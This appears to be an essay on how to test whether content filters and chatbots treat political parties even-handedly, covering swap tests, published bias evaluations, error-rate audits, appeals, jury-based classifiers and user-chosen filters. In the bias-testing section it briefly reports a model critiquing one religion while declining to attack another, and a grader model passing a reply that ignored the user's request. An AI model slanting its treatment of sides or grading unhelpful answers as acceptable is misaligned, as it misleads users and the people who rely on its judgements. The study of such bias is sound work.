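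Some posts have no true counterpart. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which people use as an insult, whereas hardly anyone uses "That's so straight" that way. For a political example, suppose party A's supporters burned down a courthouse in March, and one of them now writes, "Time to finish what we started in March." That post is a threat. If party B's supporters have burned nothing, the same post from one of them would have no clear meaning, so the filter ought to treat the two versions differently.

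Ideologies are even harder to pair. The counterpart of a call to replace parliament with workers' councils might be a call for military rule, absolute monarchy or government by business leaders, and the choice among these largely determines whether the filter will look biased.

Garg and colleagues reduce the problem by focusing on harmless comments, where they expect fewer such asymmetries. An operator could likewise start with posts that its policy clearly permits, such as "I'm canvassing for party A on Saturday" or an angry complaint about a minister's record. If the filter flags one version of such a post and not the other, the flag is almost certainly a mistake.

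A filter can also pass every swap test and still treat the parties very unequally. Suppose party A's extremists threaten people with ropes and party B's with lamp posts. A filter that recognises only ropes will make the same decision whichever party a post names, but it will miss all of party B's threats. Garg and colleagues note more generally that a classifier can satisfy their test and completely fail to have equal error rates, or the reverse. A filter that flags nothing passes every swap test too, so the results mean little unless the operator also reports recall.

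### How developers test chatbots

AI developers use similar tests to check whether their chatbots treat political sides alike. These tests measure what a model writes, not what it would remove, so a good score is only indirect evidence that the same model would be neutral as a filter. But they show how much a measurement of neutrality depends on its design.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics and words each one in five ways, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A language model then grades the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

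- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The Decoder reported an example in which an answer that openly agreed with a loaded criticism scored 0.67 and one that set out several perspectives scored 0.00. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and the liberal ones had the most effect. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero overall.

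OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in real use showed signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how rarely people discuss politics with it. If one reply in 100 concerns politics, fewer than 1% of political replies show such signs, but if only one in 1,000 does, the share could be almost 10%.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one pair, for example, the first request is to argue for the Democrats' health policy and the second is to argue for the Republicans'. A model grades whether the two replies are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a later run, in which Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%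 and its predecessor Mythos 5 scored 94.9%. Much of the improvement was on requests for humorous political stories and for persuasion. Mythos 5.1 also refused 2.1% of requests, compared with 5.1% for Mythos 5.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the main grader in 2025, so Anthropic checked it against other models. Claude agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. Part of the disagreement between Claude and GPT-5 was about what even-handedness requires. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

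Phan and colleagues set a stricter test. They asked models to praise and criticise paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism, and had GPT-5.5 check each pair of replies for 38 techniques of slanting, including selective caveats and unrepresentative examples. They also ran Anthropic's set of requests on some of the same models:

| Model | Anthropic's even-handedness test | Symmetry of framing |
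|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 82% | 33.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53% | 25.2% |

The two tests rank these four models in the same order but give very different impressions of how neutral they are, and neither percentage is the true one. Anthropic says that adding more dimensions makes any model less likely to pass, and that it chose a "happy medium". Scores like these are useful for comparing models, or successive versions of one model, but they can't show that any of them is neutral.

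The stricter test also depends on its pairings. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to make "a blanket attack" on Islam. This clearly treats the two religions unequally, but Phan and colleagues can count it as left-wing bias only by coding Islam as a left-wing topic and Christianity as a right-wing one, which many conservative Muslims and left-wing Christians would find odd.

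Developers can train models to do better on both tests. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on roughly 1,000 prompts, which raised its symmetry of framing from 20.9% to 61.5% and its score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%. The training rewarded answers that fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, both written by another model. The researchers acknowledge that if the examples are lopsided, the trained model will learn a lopsided standard of balance.

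### Publishing error rates for each side

When base rates differ, an imperfect filter can't keep precision, false positive rates and detection rates all equal between two parties. But its operator can announce which measure it will equalise and how large a gap it will accept, then publish the results. A platform that deletes posts might promise that neither party's false positive rate will exceed 1.5 times the other's.

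Reviewers can check this promise by reading a small sample of flagged posts. In the earlier example, the filter flagged 20,000 of party A's million posts and 10,000 of party B's. If reviewers read a random 400 of each party's flagged posts, they might estimate that about 20% of each party's flags are wrong, give or take four percentage points. That gives about 4,000 wrong flags for party A and 2,000 for party B. Since nearly all of each party's million posts are permitted, the false positive rates are roughly 0.4% and 0.2%, so the platform has broken its promise.

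Measuring how many violations the filter misses takes far more work. The filter left up 980,000 of party A's posts, of which 4,000 broke the policy, so reviewers who read a random 1,000 of the posts left up would find only about four violations. An operator that promises equal detection rates needs a much larger audit, or has to sample more heavily from posts that scored just below the threshold.

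No large platform seems to publish error rates by political side. The Digital Services Act sets a precedent for reporting errors by group, because it requires the largest platforms to break down their figures on the accuracy of automated moderation by EU language. But politics is harder to record than language, so a platform would have to infer users' parties, at least for the audit sample. Renault and colleagues' study of Community Notes showed that the method of inference can noticeably change the result.

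If the parties dispute the definition of extremism, the operator can ask reviewers from both to label the same 800 posts and publish both sets of rates. Fisher and colleagues suggest a similar disclosure for AI systems, a "political nutrition label" that lists a system's leanings and their possible sources. They warn that a government could abuse the idea by requiring labels that favour the ruling party.

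### Notice, reasons and appeal

Another approach is to test how the platform reaches and corrects its decisions. Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe their moderation tools in their terms, and to apply their restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate" way, with regard for users' fundamental rights. Under other articles, a platform must tell users why it restricted a post, which rule it relied on and whether software made the decision. Users then generally have at least six months to complain, and the platform can't leave those complaints to software alone. They can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

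An auditor can check most of this without defining extremism, by counting how many users received reasons, how long appeals took and how often reviewers changed the result. The duties have had a large effect, since platforms have reversed millions of decisions on appeal. But an appeal procedure can still be poor. In October 2025 the Commission found provisionally that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems didn't appear to let users submit explanations or supporting evidence. That would make it hard for a mourner or a journalist to explain why they posted a picture of a dead fighter.

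Appeals catch individual mistakes but are much worse at catching unequal enforcement, because someone who appeals usually knows only about their own post. Their results also depend on who appeals. If party A's supporters appeal twice as often as party B's, they will have more posts restored even if reviewers treat every appeal alike.

The most serious objection is that a partisan rule can be enforced through a flawless process. Suppose the network bans calls to let parliament overrule the constitutional court. It notifies every author, quotes the rule, has a person hear each appeal and upholds every removal, because every post did break the rule. Party A's supporters have no grounds to complain about the process, but the network has still taken party B's side in a constitutional dispute.

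The Act offers some protection against this because it requires platforms to apply their rules in a "proportionate" way, with regard for freedom of expression, which lets a regulator or court look beyond the rules' wording. It is uncertain how far this protects lawful but unpopular opinions. A review body helps more if it can criticise the rules as well as apply them. The Oversight Board could tell Meta that its rule on "shaheed" was wrong, whereas Appeals Centre Europe decides cases under the platforms' existing policies. Neither body can end disagreement over a rule, but public reasons show opponents which rule to challenge.

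### Choosing a jury

An operator can also say openly whose judgement its filter follows. *Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier built for this purpose. It learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment, instead of merging all the annotators' labels into one answer. The operator specifies the characteristics of the jury's members, the software selects matching annotators, and their predicted votes determine the classification. When practitioners composed their own juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

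Suppose 80% of party B's supporters and 20% of party A's would remove a post about the constitutional court, and the network uses juries of 12. A jury with eight of party B's supporters and four of party A's would cast about seven votes for removal on average, and the reverse composition about five. With six from each party, the average vote is a tie, so the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. If the network required a majority within each party's half of the jury to remove a post, it would usually leave this one up but still remove a threat that both sides condemn.

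This method makes explicit a choice that majority voting hides, but it doesn't make the choice neutral. Someone still has to decide whether small parties get seats, and whether the people a post attacks should have more say than others. The predictions may also be poor for groups with few annotators. Most hate-speech datasets don't record annotators' politics, so an operator would probably have to collect new labels. The operator can then test the system by withholding some annotators' answers from the software and checking whether it predicts them equally well for each party.

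Telling a language model to judge posts as a conservative or a liberal would is cheaper than using real jurors. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested such personas on hate speech against political groups. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, left-wing personas flagged more posts than right-wing ones, whichever side the posts attacked. With two larger models, each persona was more sensitive to attacks on its own side. Real people may be less partisan, since Appel and colleagues found little favouritism when they asked people about false headlines. An operator should compare simulated jurors' judgments with those of real jurors before counting them as votes.

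### Letting users choose

Platforms can avoid some of these disputes by letting each user choose a filter. Since 2024 Bluesky has let people subscribe to independent labelling services and decide whether to hide posts with a given label, show them behind a warning or display them normally. This approach combines what Fisher and colleagues call reflective neutrality and neutrality through diversity.

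Whether people want such tools depends on what they think a filter is for. Jhaver and Zhang surveyed 984 American adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. People who strongly supported free speech tended to prefer personal settings, while those who thought the content harmed other people leaned towards moderation by the platform.

The second group has a point, because a personal filter hides a post only from the person who uses it. If the rope post is a call for a lynching, hiding it from the councillors doesn't make them safer. The danger comes from people willing to take part, who can still see the post and are the least likely to switch on an extremism filter. User choice therefore works better for offensive opinions than for incitement, and Bluesky still removes some content for everybody.

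Letting users choose a filter also leaves important decisions with the platform, which sets the default that many users never change and decides which services appear in the menu. Fisher and colleagues suggest measuring diversity by how much different systems' answers vary, but adding a filter that flags posts at random could raise a menu's score. A menu could also offer ten filters that all run on the same language model and apply its interpretation of every ambiguous rule. A better test would run all the filters on the same disputed posts and check whether supporters of each party can find one whose decisions they accept. Even if a menu passes, people who choose filters that suit them may see less of their opponents' arguments, as Fisher and colleagues also note.
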